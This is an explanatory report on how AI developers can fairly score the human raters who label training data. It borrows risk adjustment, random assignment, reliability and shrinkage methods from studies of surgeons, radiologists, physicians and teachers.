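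Deleting contested examples can still make sense for training, because a pair of answers on which careful people can't agree may teach a reward model very little. There is less evidence for removing raters with low agreement rates. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out such workers didn't improve their reward model, although they had already fired the weakest ones. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns from HealthBench, the overall rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

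When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer from three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected only one answer per comparison, because they preferred to spend the money on more comparisons.

### Reviewers and written criteria

Many developers have a second person check a rater's or demonstrator's work. Each annotation in the first *HelpSteer* dataset went through at least two human reviews. At Meta, content managers read the demonstrations for *Llama 2* and approved, edited or rejected them. An approved answer had to fit the conversation, follow the instructions, contain no writing errors and avoid listed types of harmful content. The criteria didn't include factual accuracy, although Meta had asked the demonstrators to be truthful, so a fluent tax answer with the wrong threshold could be approved.

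GDPval relied more on reviewers from the relevant occupation. A generalist first checked that each task met the project's requirements. Someone from the occupation then judged whether the task was realistic and whether a colleague could complete it, and a third reviewer worked with the writer until the task was good enough. Tasks received five human reviews on average. OpenAI's researchers initially read every task and promoted the writers whose work was consistently good. The best of these became lead reviewers, who found and trained others.

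Promotion from within uses a long sample of real work, which is better evidence than a quiz. But the first people promoted were those the researchers admired, and they influenced who was promoted later. No researcher could have been an expert in all 44 occupations. If the first nurses promoted had all learned the same outdated procedure, later reviewers might approve it too. Good task writers may also be harsh or erratic reviewers, since the two jobs need different skills. OpenAI's researchers guarded against some of these problems by rechecking tasks that reviewers had approved.

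Experts increasingly write their standards in advance as a list of criteria, called a rubric. For the man with a bad back who asks about paracetamol, a pharmacist might write that a good reply includes the correct daily maximum, a question about alcohol and a warning about cold remedies that contain the same drug. Graders then check each point separately. In HealthBench, physicians wrote the criteria, and an AI model, GPT-4.1, could apply them. Its grades matched physicians' grades about as well as physicians' grades matched each other.

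Newer medical tests use the same method with more checking. *InclusionMed* (2026), which brings several of these tests together, describes HealthBench Professional as 525 cases, each with its own physician-written rubric. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that at least three physicians reviewed every case over three rounds. In a related test, PhysicianBench, AI agents work with electronic health records. It combines rubrics with software checks on whether the agent left the record in the right state, so part of each score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

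When graders use a rubric, choosing the right experts to write it matters more than choosing the right graders. A rubric writer who forgets to mention alcohol affects every grade for that case, including those an AI model gives later, while a careless grader affects only their own grades. In HealthBench, the choice of criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in verdicts, about seven times as much as the choice of physician. Some of that difference exists because some criteria are harder to meet than others, whoever wrote them.

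### Whether developers adjust for difficulty

The difficulty of the comparisons a rater judges can distort the rater's record. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, the least proficient raters agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, and the most proficient agreed with them about 85% of the time on the easiest. But researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, so difficulty alone can produce most of that range.

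A rater who does exactly as well as a researcher might match the staff on 80% of easy comparisons and 65% of hard ones. This rater would score 77% on a test with 80% easy and 20% hard comparisons, passing a 75% cut-off, but would score 68% and fail if the proportions were reversed.

The selection procedures published for the summarisation project, InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant, *Llama 2* and GDPval don't include any adjustment for differences in how hard each person's tasks are. Giving every candidate the same entrance test avoids the problem, but once the real work starts, some raters can get a harder mix of tasks than others. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to skip requests that were very unclear. Anthropic's and Meta's raters wrote their own prompts, so they partly chose how hard their comparisons would be. Bai and colleagues suspected that experienced workers drifted towards more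 esoteric conversations, which could make them look less reliable.

Developers often have the information they would need for an adjustment. Meta's raters marked how much better their preferred reply was, and the safety reward model matched their choice on 94% of pairs with a significant difference but only 55% of those with a negligible one. Meta used these marks to train its reward models to give clearly better replies a bigger lead. GDPval's experts rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5 as part of a quality check. HealthBench Professional adjusts scores for the length of replies, but it is scoring AI models, not the physicians who judge them.

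Developers vary in how much they disclose. Meta published its pass marks and OpenAI published its soft cut-offs for InstructGPT, but the account of GDPval's recruitment mentions a quiz without giving a pass mark. Coyne notes that technical reports often give only partial reasons for such choices, or none. Data vendors could be adjusting scores privately, but outsiders could not check how.

Of these projects, the summarisation work came closest to comparing raters fairly. Most pairs of summaries went to a single rater, but 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a pool that others also answered. Stiennon and colleagues treated the resulting agreement rates as crude measures of quality and used the disagreements to show raters where they might improve.

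## Adjusting a track record for the difficulty of the cases

Most raters' records come from ordinary work, in which some raters get harder cases than others, rather than from shared questions like those in OpenAI's summarisation project. Hospitals have dealt with such differences for decades through risk adjustment, which compares each surgeon's results with the results expected of an average surgeon treating the same patients.

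### Expected results and the O/E ratio

The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) explains how the state scores its heart surgeons and hospitals:

1. Hospitals report about 40 facts about each patient, such as age and kidney failure. Analysts find out which of these predict death and fit a model that gives each patient a predicted risk.
2. For each surgeon, the analysts add up the patients' predicted risks. The total is the number of deaths to expect from a surgeon who performs exactly as well as the state average.
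3. They divide the surgeon's actual deaths by the expected deaths. The result is the O/E ratio (observed over expected), and a ratio below 1 means fewer deaths than expected.
4. They multiply the ratio by the statewide death rate to get a risk-adjusted death rate.

A simple choice for the model is logistic regression, as *Direct risk standardisation* (2013) explains. It gives patient $i$ a risk of

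$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_{i1}+\dots+b_kx_{ik})}}$$

where the $x$'s are the facts about the patient and the $b$'s are the weights that best fit the deaths among all patients.

Suppose 3% of a state's heart patients die after surgery. The model puts a fifth of patients at high risk (11%) and the rest at low risk (1%). Surgeons X and Y have each operated on 200 patients.

| | Surgeon X | Surgeon Y |
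|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 120 | 190 |
| High-risk patients | 80 | 10 |
| Deaths | 8 | 4 |
| Raw death rate | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 3 |
| O/E ratio | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 2.4% | 4.0% |

X's patients died twice as often as Y's, but X lost two fewer patients than an average surgeon would have lost with the same cases, and Y lost one more. Adjusting for difficulty therefore reverses the ranking. Luck could easily explain Y's result, though, because one fewer death would have brought Y's ratio of actual to expected deaths down to 1.

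In New York's figures for 2015, 3.14% of the 255 bypass patients at Maimonides Medical Center died, compared with 2.11% of the 474 at Buffalo General Hospital. But Maimonides had the highest expected death rate of the state's 38 hospitals, at 2.28%, while Buffalo General's was 1.25%. After adjustment, the rates were 2.14% for Maimonides and 2.62% for Buffalo General, which reversed their order. The raw ranking was therefore a poor guide, though the margins of error overlap too heavily to show that Maimonides was better.

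To adjust raters' records in the same way, a developer needs items with known answers and facts about each item, such as its subject, its language and how close the two responses are in quality. The model then predicts how likely an average rater is to get each item wrong.

Raters A and B together got 4% of the easy items wrong and 32% of the hard ones. At those rates, A would be expected to make 9.6 errors on 80 easy and 20 hard items (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.32). A made 12, for an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 1.25. B would be expected to make 26.4 errors on 20 easy and 80 hard items, and made 24, for a ratio of 0.91. Multiplying each ratio by the overall error rate of 18% gives adjusted error rates of 22.5% for A and 16.4% for B, although B's raw error rate was twice A's.

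For demonstrators, the bad outcome might be a factual error that a reviewer finds or a program that fails its tests. A tax adviser who answers questions about company mergers would be compared with the average adviser's error rate on mergers, not with the record of a colleague who mostly answers questions about home offices.

### Difficulty that the records miss

Surgeon Y would look average if each patient's true risk were half a percentage point higher than the model's estimate. Over 200 patients, that would raise the expected deaths from three to four, the same as the actual number, for a ratio of 1. Surgeons can often see frailty that the database doesn't record, so errors of this size are quite possible.

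New York leaves patients in cardiogenic shock, who have dangerously low blood pressure, out of its figures. It does so partly because its data don't always show how great their risk is, and partly because it wanted surgeons to feel free to accept them. For 2013–2015, the state removed 610 of these operations, about 1% of the total. A developer could likewise leave out items whose difficulty nobody can estimate, but would lose evidence about who handles them best.

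*Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies* tested how well adjustment works when information is missing. The researchers selected patients from two large randomised trials to imitate studies without random assignment, then compared the adjusted results with those of the trials. None of the four adjustment methods adequately removed the bias, and logistic regression made it worse on average. The trials compared treatments rather than doctors, but comparisons of doctors rely on the same kind of adjustment.

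Adjustment can make a comparison worse if a recorded fact means different things in different places. The health researcher Jon Nicholl named this the "constant risk fallacy" in 2007. The fallacy is to assume that the fact carries the same risk everywhere. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* gives the example of two identical unconscious stroke patients, one with a recorded diagnosis of stroke and the other of syncope (fainting).

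Suppose two hospitals each treat 100 such patients, and 20 die at each. The model gives stroke a 20% risk of death and fainting a 2% risk. If the first hospital records every patient as a stroke, it has 20 expected deaths, and its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1. If the second records half as strokes and half as fainting, it has only 11 expected deaths and a ratio of 1.82. The adjustment makes the second hospital look far worse, even though the raw death rates are equal.

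Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Mohammed and colleagues argued that it was unsafe to adjust hospital death rates using two common measures, emergency admission and an index of patients' other illnesses. *Monitoring mortality*, a published reply, accepts that poor coding affects the ratios but argues that the size of the effect is what matters. It also objects that one of their examples was extreme and used artificial data. The example of the two hospitals above is also extreme and uses artificial data.

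One remedy is to adjust for measurements rather than labels. *Index Blood Tests* uses blood results and a score based on vital signs, which depend less on how a hospital describes its patients. AI developers have the same problem when two data vendors both tag items as "medical" but one means drug doses and the other means advice about sleep. A developer can have a single team tag everything, then check whether each tag predicts the same error rate at both vendors. If it doesn't, the tag may still cover different kinds of items at each vendor, or one vendor's raters may be better at those items. The developer can find out which by sending the same items to both vendors.

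### Features and outcomes that experts influence

A fair adjustment uses only what was true of a case before the expert started work. Suppose a model predicts 6 deaths among a surgeon's patients and 9 die, partly because careless technique makes 20 of them bleed heavily. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) is 1.5. If the model counted heavy bleeding as a risk factor that adds 15 percentage points to a patient's risk of death, expected deaths would rise to 9 and the ratio would fall to 1, hiding the effect of the surgeon's own mistakes.

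When adjusting rating data for difficulty, a developer should avoid using a rater's own marks of how much better the preferred reply was, like those Meta collected. A rater who overlooks a dangerous error may mark the difference as negligible, which would make the case look hard and excuse the oversight. Other people's marks on the same pair don't have this problem. A developer should also avoid adjusting for the time a rater spent on an item or the length of a demonstrator's answer, since both depend partly on the person's skill.

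Experts can also distort the model. Li, Dick and colleagues (2007), in *Misspecification Issues in Risk Adjustment and Construction of Outcome-Based Quality Indicators*, warn that O/E measures may be biased if the method ignores how quality, risk and outcomes affect each other. This could happen if the best surgeons treat the sickest patients, as they tended to in the earlier study of New York. For example, 12% of very sick patients might die with an average surgeon, but only 9% with the surgeons who actually treat them. The model would then predict a 9% death rate for these patients, so the surgeons would be judged against a standard that their own skill had raised, and they would look closer to average than they are. Analysts can reduce the problem by comparing patients of the same surgeon to estimate each risk factor's effect.

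Some outcomes are missing from a track record because of what the expert decided. A surgeon's death rate covers only the patients who had surgery. If two surgeons see similar patients and one turns away anybody who looks frail, that surgeon will have a lower death rate, even if surgery was the frail patients' best chance. Raters who skip confusing items improve their records in the same way. A developer can limit this by recording every skip and requiring answers to a random sample of skipped items.

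Even after treating a patient, a doctor may not learn whether the diagnosis was right. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics to someone wrongly diagnosed with pneumonia may never discover the mistake, because the patient gets better anyway.

### Comparing people who do different work

O/E ratios can mislead even if the model is right about every patient. Suppose two equally good surgeons each lose 2% of their low-risk patients and 10% of their high-risk ones. With X's patients, one would average 10.4 deaths, for a ratio of 1.04 and an adjusted death rate of 3.1%. With Y's patients, the other would average 4.8 deaths, for a ratio of 1.60 and an adjusted rate of 4.8%. Both surgeons' death rates are twice the average for low-risk patients and slightly below it for high-risk ones, so the ratio is higher for the surgeon who mostly sees low-risk patients.

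Shahian and Normand (2008), in *Comparison of risk-adjusted hospital outcomes*, therefore advise against using adjusted results to compare two hospitals directly unless their case mixes overlap reasonably well. An O/E ratio compares a hospital with an average one treating the same patients. The New York State Department of Health claims more for its adjusted rate, calling it the best estimate of what a hospital's death rate would be with the statewide mix of patients. Both surgeons in the example would lose 3.6% of patients in a statewide mix, but their adjusted rates are 3.1% and 4.8%. Manktelow, Evans and Draper, in *Differences in case-mix can influence the comparison of standardised mortality ratios*, found that case mix can create such differences in children's intensive care even with optimal risk adjustment.

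Direct standardisation avoids the problem. It works out each person's results for each type of case, then weights them by the same mix of cases for everyone. Giving Raters A and B equal shares of easy and hard items did this. But everyone needs enough cases of every type. Surgeon Y had only 10 high-risk patients, so one more death among them would raise Y's standardised death rate by 2 percentage points.

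Sometimes the cases that two groups rate hardly overlap, as when one group rates dangerous prompts and the other rates recipes. A developer would then do better to rank people within each type of work than on a single list.

### Deciding whose case it was

Before adjusting an expert's track record, someone has to decide which cases belong in it. Mehrotra, Adams and colleagues (2010), in *Is Physician Cost Profiling Ready for Prime Time?*, studied the scores that health insurers use to label physicians as high-cost or low-cost. Their data covered more than 13,700 physicians and 1.1 million adults in Massachusetts. Insurers commonly group care into episodes, each covering one patient's treatment for one condition, and assign each episode to the physician with the largest share of its costs. When the researchers tried 11 other assignment rules, between 17% and 61% of physicians changed category,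 depending on the rule.

In the researchers' example, a patient with heart disease sees her primary care doctor four times at $100 a visit and a cardiologist once for $175. She also has a $500 stress test. A rule that counts visits assigns her to the primary care doctor, but a rule that counts costs assigns her to the cardiologist if the cardiologist billed for the test.

*The effect of different attribution rules on individual physician cost profiles*, the full study, reports that the share of episodes that could be assigned to a physician ranged from 20% to 69%, depending on the rule. One category was for physicians with too few cases to score, so some physicians may have changed category only because they had enough cases under one rule but not another. The study also measured cost rather than quality. Still, a physician's category depended heavily on the choice of rule, which had nothing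 to do with how the physician worked.

AI developers must decide whom to credit when several people work on the same answer, as they did in GDPval. Suppose a writer gets a tax threshold wrong and a reviewer corrects it. If the writer gets credit for the finished answer, the developer never sees the mistake. If the reviewer gets the credit, their score depends partly on how good the drafts were. If the developer saves every version, they can score the writer on the first draft and the reviewer on which errors they caught and missed.

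The method of adjustment can matter as much as the rule for assigning cases. *Variability in the measurement of hospital-wide mortality rates* (Shahian, Wolf and colleagues, 2010) describes how Massachusetts gave four vendors the same data on 2,528,624 hospital discharges. In Harvard Medical School's *Mortality Rates Unreliable Measure of Hospital Quality*, Shahian called it "troubling" that the four methods gave such different results. A developer can run a similar check by scoring raters under several reasonable assignment rules and adjustment methods. If a rater scores very well under one and is mediocre under the rest, the high score is weak evidence of skill.

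### Random assignment

If a computer assigns cases at random, nobody has to record everything that makes a case difficult. One expert may still get harder cases by luck, but that matters less as each expert handles more cases.

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022), Chan, Gentzkow and Yu analysed millions of chest X-rays from the US health system for veterans, where the choice of radiologist is close to random because it depends largely on who is working at the time. They compared radiologists at the same location and similar times, who should have had similar patients. They counted a case as missed if the radiologist didn't diagnose pneumonia but the patient received that diagnosis within the next ten days.

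The radiologists differed a lot. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%.

A radiologist might diagnose more pneumonia than others because they are more willing to diagnose on weak evidence, or because they are less skilled at telling sick patients from healthy ones. If radiologists differed only in willingness, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer cases. Chan and colleagues found that those who diagnosed more also tended to miss more, so the radiologists must have differed in skill.

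Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia. One diagnoses 100 patients and misses 10 cases. The other diagnoses 130 and misses 20. In practice, nobody can directly count the healthy patients each of them diagnosed by mistake, but random assignment makes it possible to compare these false alarms. If $S$ patients are sick, $D$ receive a diagnosis and $M$ are missed cases, then

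$$\text{false alarms} = D - (S - M) = D + M - S$$

Nobody knows $S$, but random assignment makes it about the same for both radiologists, so it cancels out of the comparison. The radiologist who diagnosed more patients had 40 more false alarms (150 − 110) and also 10 more misses, so being more cautious can't explain both.

Using a fuller model, Chan and colleagues estimated that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnosis decisions. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*, weaker radiologists diagnose more often because they are less sure of what they see, and radiologists consider a missed case worse than an unnecessary treatment.

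The 39% figure depends on the model's assumptions about how radiologists decide. The count of misses also leaves out patients who recovered without a diagnosis or went elsewhere. The finding that radiologists who diagnose more often also miss more cases needs fewer assumptions, but it still assumes that the radiologists had similar patients.

A developer that hires people to flag dangerous replies also needs to distinguish caution from skill. Someone who flags 13% of replies when colleagues flag 10% may be more cautious, or may be worse at recognising danger. Clearer instructions could change how cautious a rater is, but they won't do much for a rater who can't tell which replies are dangerous. The developer can find out which explanation is right by assigning replies at random and having experts check a sample of those each rater didn't flag.

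Giving every expert the same cases removes even the differences in difficulty that random assignment leaves by chance. In *Can clinicians identify community-acquired pneumonia on ultralow-dose CT?*, ten clinicians each assessed the same 128 patients' scans. Individual clinicians caught between 62% and 94% of the pneumonia cases and correctly cleared between 30% and 89% of the other patients. Case mix can't explain any of that spread. Consultants did no better than junior clinicians, though five of each is too few to be sure that seniority makes no difference. The clinicians were scored against a radiologist's assessment, which may itself contain mistakes. The method also takes more work than random assignment, since it required ten assessments per patient instead of one.

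### Testing adjusted scores on randomly assigned work

Random assignment can also show whether adjusted scores from ordinary work are accurate. *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement* (Kane and Staiger, 2008) tested this with teachers in Los Angeles. Researchers score teachers by their "value added", which compares pupils' test results with those expected from their earlier scores and backgrounds. Like an O/E ratio, this score could be wrong if schools give some teachers easier classes for reasons the data don't show.

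Kane and Staiger first calculated teachers' scores from four years of ordinary teaching. Principals then drew up two class lists for each pair of teachers, on the condition that the principals would be equally happy if the teachers swapped. The school district decided at random whether to swap the teachers. The experiment covered 78 pairs of classes and 3,194 pupils.

The researchers asked how much of the predicted gap between two teachers appeared in their new classes' results. If the scores predict a 10-point gap and the classes end up 10 points apart, the slope is 1. If they end up 5 points apart, the slope is 0.5, which means the predicted gap was too large. The researchers had already pulled the less reliable scores towards the average to keep luck in the earlier results from distorting the test.

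| How the score was calculated | Slope in maths | Slope in English |
|---|---|---|
| Average test results, no adjustment | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Adjusted for earlier results and pupils' and classmates' characteristics | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| Each pupil compared with their own results in other years | 1.86 | 2.14 |

Raw averages made the differences between teachers look about twice as large as they were. Adjusting for pupils' earlier results largely fixed this. Comparing pupils only with themselves, which sounds stricter, made the differences look about half their real size. A developer therefore can't assume that a more elaborate adjustment is better.

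Even accurate adjusted scores miss a lot. Kane and Staiger estimated that real differences between teachers could explain at most 42.5% of the variation between paired maths classes, with pupils and luck accounting for the rest. The best scores explained 22.6% of the variation, or about 53% of that maximum. The teachers' effects also faded by roughly half in each of the next two years, so a score that correctly predicts this year's results may be a poor guide to lasting benefit.

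The experiment had some gaps. Principals withdrew 19 of the 97 eligible pairs, and about 15% of pupils had changed teacher by the time of the test. The researchers still counted every pupil under the teacher they started with. The principals' condition may matter more, because it probably kept out teachers a principal was determined to match with particular pupils.

Rothstein raised a more basic objection to value-added scores in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*. Using data from North Carolina, he found that standard models showed fifth-grade teachers having large "effects" on their pupils' progress in fourth grade. Teachers can't affect what pupils learned before they met, so the models must have been measuring how schools sort pupils into classes. The same sorting might also create false effects on pupils' progress in fifth grade.

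*Assessing the Rothstein Falsification Test* argues that failing this test doesn't prove that the scores are biased. If schools sorted pupils by their earlier results, for example, next year's teacher would be linked to last year's progress, but a score that adjusts for earlier results could still be accurate. Kane and Staiger found only weak correlations, from 0.04 to 0.12, between teachers' effectiveness and their pupils' expected results in Los Angeles, New York and Boston. This makes serious bias less likely, though it covers only the differences between pupils that schools had recorded.

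A later experiment gives the scores qualified support. The research network J-PAL reports that each predicted one-unit difference between teachers produced a difference of 0.96 units on state tests but only 0.66 on tests that required more analysis and writing. However, many pupils didn't stay with their assigned teachers, and Ravitch (2013) reports in *A Review of the Latest Gates MET Study* that Rothstein concluded this compromised the experiment. The lower figure also suggests that developers who score raters on easily marked questions may overestimate how much those raters differ on harder work.

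A developer can repeat the Los Angeles test far more easily than a school or hospital could, because software can shuffle tasks without moving a pupil or delaying a patient's treatment. The developer would calculate adjusted scores from past work, assign the next batch at random and check whether the predicted gaps between raters appear. Some limits would remain, since raters can't judge text in a language they don't know and not everyone should have to read violent prompts. The developer can randomise among the people qualified for each kind of work, and attribute every item to the person who received it, even if they skip it.

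Such a test shows only whether the scores can be used to compare people within a group. J-PAL makes the same point about the teachers, whom the experiment compared only within schools. To compare raters from different groups, the developer would need some items that both groups can judge.

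## How many cases a score needs before it can be trusted

Scores adjusted for difficulty still depend partly on luck. Rater B got 70% of the hard items right and Rater A got 60%, but A had judged only 20 of them, so two more correct answers would have brought A level. Before acting on a score, a developer needs to know how much of the gap between raters reflects skill rather than luck.

### Score reliability

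Score reliability is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences between people. It is 0 when every difference comes from luck and 1 when none does. For a score that averages $n$ checked items,

$$R = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/n}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance (squared standard deviation) of people's true scores, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of one person's results across items. Luck matters less as $n$ grows because good and bad luck tend to cancel out.

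Suppose raters get 80% of items right on average, and their true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which puts about two-thirds of them between 75% and 85%. The variance between raters is 5² = 25. A single right-or-wrong answer from someone who is right 80% of the time has a variance of 80 × 20 = 1,600, so over 50 items luck adds 1,600/50 = 32 to the variance of the scores. Reliability is then 25/(25 + 32), or about 0.44, which means more than half of the variation in these raters' scores is luck. Reliability reaches 0.50 at 64 items and 0.70 at about 150.

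John Adams's 2009 tutorial on scoring doctors, written for the US research organisation RAND, gives a common rule of thumb that calls for a reliability of 0.90 for conclusions about individuals and 0.70 to 0.80 for groups. These thresholds are conventions, so the tutorial's calculations of the errors they allow are useful. They cover a scheme that labels the top-scoring quarter of doctors as high performers. The table adds the number of items that the raters above would need.

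| Reliability | Items needed per rater | People truly in the top quarter who miss the label | Other people who get the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64 | 39.0% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | About 150 | 28.9% | 9.8% |
| 0.90 | 576 | 16.3% | 5.5% |

At a reliability of 0.50, about 39% of the people labeled as top quarter don't belong there. That share is higher than it might seem from the last column because three times as many people are outside the top quarter as in it.

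A developer can't observe the true spread between raters but can estimate it by subtracting the variance due to luck from the variance of their scores. If many raters answer 50 items each and their scores have a variance of 57, luck explains about 32 of that, which leaves about 25 for real differences between raters.

The spread depends on who is in the group, so the same test can be reliable for one group and unreliable for another. Meta's 31-question test for *Llama 2* would have a reliability of about 0.66 if candidates averaged 80% and their true spread was 10 points, but only 0.33 if the spread was 5 points. Screening makes the remaining raters more alike, and so harder to rank. If screening cut the true spread to 2.5 points, the developer would need 256 items per rater to reach a reliability of 0.50 and about 600 to reach 0.70.

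High reliability also doesn't make a score fair. A rater who always gets easy items will have a high score that becomes more reliable with every batch. The developer has to adjust for item difficulty first, for example with an O/E ratio, and then work out how many cases the adjusted score needs.

### Shrinkage

A rater who gets 90% on 50 items has probably been both good and lucky. The best estimate of their true accuracy gives the score a weight equal to its reliability and gives the rest to the group average:

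$$0.44 \times 90\% + 0.56 \times 80\% = 84.4\%$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage. It is equivalent to adding 64 imaginary items to everyone's record, answered correctly at the group's average rate of 80%. The rater got 45 of 50 right, and the imaginary items add 51.2 of 64, which makes 96.2 of 114, or 84.4%. The imaginary items largely determine the score when a record is short and hardly affect it when the record is long.

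If true accuracy follows a bell curve, this rater's is probably between 77% and 92%, with about a one in eight chance that it is below the group average.

Shrinkage doesn't change the order of raters who have all answered the same number of items, but it can reverse the order when the numbers differ. A rater who got 87% right on 400 items has a score reliability of 0.86 and an estimated accuracy of 86.0%, which is higher than the estimate for the rater who got 90% right on 50 items.

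### How reliable doctors' scores are

US insurers' cost scores for physicians depend heavily on the rule for assigning cases, and they are also often unreliable. *Physician Cost Profiling* (Adams, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2010) estimated the reliability of each physician's score using 2004 and 2005 claims from four Massachusetts health plans.

Median reliability ranged from 0.05 in vascular surgery to 0.79 in gastroenterology and in ear, nose and throat medicine. The upper end of this range is unclear, because a summary that the same team published later that year gives a higher top figure, 0.97 for dermatology. Across all specialties, 59% of physicians had scores with reliability below 0.70. The researchers estimated that a two-tier scheme, which labels the quarter of physicians with the lowest scores "lower cost", would put 22% of physicians in the wrong tier.

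That error rate is worse than it sounds, because if a quarter of physicians really are lower-cost, an insurer that gave nobody the label would misclassify only 25%. Mehrotra and colleagues report that among physicians labelled lower-cost, the label was wrong for half of the internal medicine specialists and two-thirds of the cardiovascular surgeons. Random labels would be wrong about three-quarters of the time, so the scores did contain some information.

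Insurers often require a minimum number of cases, such as 30 episodes, before they score a physician. Mehrotra and colleagues found this a poor guide to reliability. Two physicians in their study each had more than 250 episodes, but one had a reliability of almost 0.95 and the other had a low one. Reliability also depends on how much physicians really differ and how much costs vary from case to case. Among cardiologists, the average episode cost $2,300 with a standard deviation of more than $13,000, so a few very expensive patients could greatly change a physician's score.

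These studies measured cost, and a doctor whose care costs little may be good or bad. *The Unreliability of Individual Physician "Report Cards"* (Hofer, Hayward and colleagues, 1999) also measured how well doctors' diabetes patients controlled their blood sugar, which is closer to quality. The study covered 3,642 patients and 232 physicians at three sites, but the blood sugar data came from only one, a large health maintenance organisation.

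After adjustment for patients' health and circumstances, differences between physicians explained only 3.3% of the variation in blood sugar control. The score of a physician with 21 patients in the study had a reliability of 0.38. Differences between physicians also explained 4% or less of the variation in hospital stays, office visits and laboratory costs. Even at 4%, a physician would need about 100 diabetes patients for a score with a reliability of 0.80, which Hofer and colleagues treat as the minimum for decisions about individuals. At the health maintenance organisation, the median primary care physician had 29 such patients and none had more than 85.

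Shrinkage also lowered the estimated savings from better practice. Based on the usual scores, the organisation could save $113 a year per diabetes patient on laboratory tests if physicians at the 90th percentile of spending worked like those at the 10th. Adjusting for reliability reduced that estimate to about $40.

The study covered one disease, and physicians may differ more in specific habits, such as whether they examine patients' feet. But raters may be harder to tell apart than these physicians. If raters' true accuracy averages 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, differences between raters explain only about 1.5% of the variation in whether a single answer is correct, and each rater must answer 256 items for their score to reach a reliability of 0.80.

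### Luck at the top of a ranking

Luck inflates the highest scores in a ranking the most, and those are the scores a developer looks at when choosing the best raters. Suppose 100 raters are each right exactly 80% of the time. If each judges 50 items, there is about an 84% chance that at least one will score 92% or more, and the developer would wrongly conclude that this rater is better than the others.

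Real differences in skill reduce this problem but don't remove it. With a reliability of 0.44, luck accounts on average for 56% of a rater's distance from the group average, so the raters furthest ahead have usually been the luckiest. A rater who tops the list with 96%, 16 points above average, has an estimated true accuracy of 87%. The nine-point difference is probably luck, and their next score will probably be lower even if they work just as well.

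The worst scores also move towards the average. Hofer and colleagues found that the tenth of physicians with the worst blood sugar scores in 1991 scored closer to the average in 1992, without any change in their choice of patients. A manager who had warned these physicians might have credited the warning for the improvement. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, gives a sporting example, the "sophomore slump", in which a player has a bad season after an especially good one.

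When records differ in length, short ones are overrepresented at both the top and bottom of the ranking. Wainer describes an analysis of fifth-grade test scores at 1,662 Pennsylvania schools, which found essentially no overall relationship between school size and scores. Yet the 50 smallest schools, 3% of the total, included six of the 50 best and nine of the 50 worst. Six is four times as many as chance would predict if size had no connection with results. A few bright or struggling pupils can change a small school's average much more than a large one's. Foundations spent heavily on creating small schools, a policy that seems justified if only the best schools are considered.

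US counties show the same pattern for kidney cancer. Both the lowest and the highest rates are mostly in rural counties with few people, where a single case changes the rate a lot. Gelman (2005), a statistician, reports that most of his students get this example wrong every year. Newcomers to a pool of raters have few scored cases, just as small counties have few people, so a bonus for the top ten scores each month would go disproportionately to people who had done little work.

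### Funnel plots and hierarchical models

A funnel plot shows the effect of record length. The developer plots each rater's score against the number of items answered, then draws limits around the group average to show how far luck alone would usually move an average rater's score. The limits narrow as records get longer, which gives the plot its funnel shape. If the average is 80%, the limits that contain 95% of average raters run from about 69% to 91% at 50 items, and from 76% to 84% at 400. A score of 87% on 400 items is therefore well above the limits, even though a score of 90% on 50 items is within them.

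Limits like these will flag about five of every 100 raters who are exactly average, so a developer with a large pool should set them wider. They also become too strict for very long records. At 10,000 items, they would flag a rater who was one point below average, though slightly harder items could easily explain the gap. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from the UK's national assessment of university research, describes how the statistician David Spiegelhalter handled this problem when comparing hospitals. His limits stop narrowing beyond a certain point to allow for imperfect risk adjustment.

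Funnel plots are good for spotting unusual raters, but they don't estimate anyone's skill, as a hierarchical model does. The model assumes that each person's true accuracy comes from a common distribution, estimates its average and spread from everyone's records, and uses them to set how far each person's score shrinks toward the average. For right-or-wrong items, the RAND tutorial recommends the beta-binomial model, which needs only how many items each person answered and how many they got right. The beta distribution describes how true accuracy varies between people, and the binomial describes the role of chance in each person's results.

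The model also gives a range for each rater's score, so the developer can see when two raters are too close to tell apart. With only five or ten raters, though, its estimate of the true spread between them is poor, so it may shrink their scores too much or too little.

### Excellent people with short records

The main objection to shrinkage is that it underrates excellent people who have done little work. Suppose a new rater whose true accuracy is 95% gets 19 of their first 20 items right. Shrinkage lowers their estimate to 83.6%, while a veteran who got 85% of 400 items right is estimated at 84.3%. If the developer keeps only the people with the highest estimates, the newcomer never gets to rate enough items to show how accurate they are.

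Strict statistical tests have a similar drawback. The RAND tutorial considers a rule that labels a doctor as good only when there is strong evidence that they are better than average. At a reliability of 0.50, this rule finds only 26% of the doctors who are truly in the top quarter. Labeling the top-scoring quarter as good finds 61% of them, but it also wrongly labels many more doctors as good.

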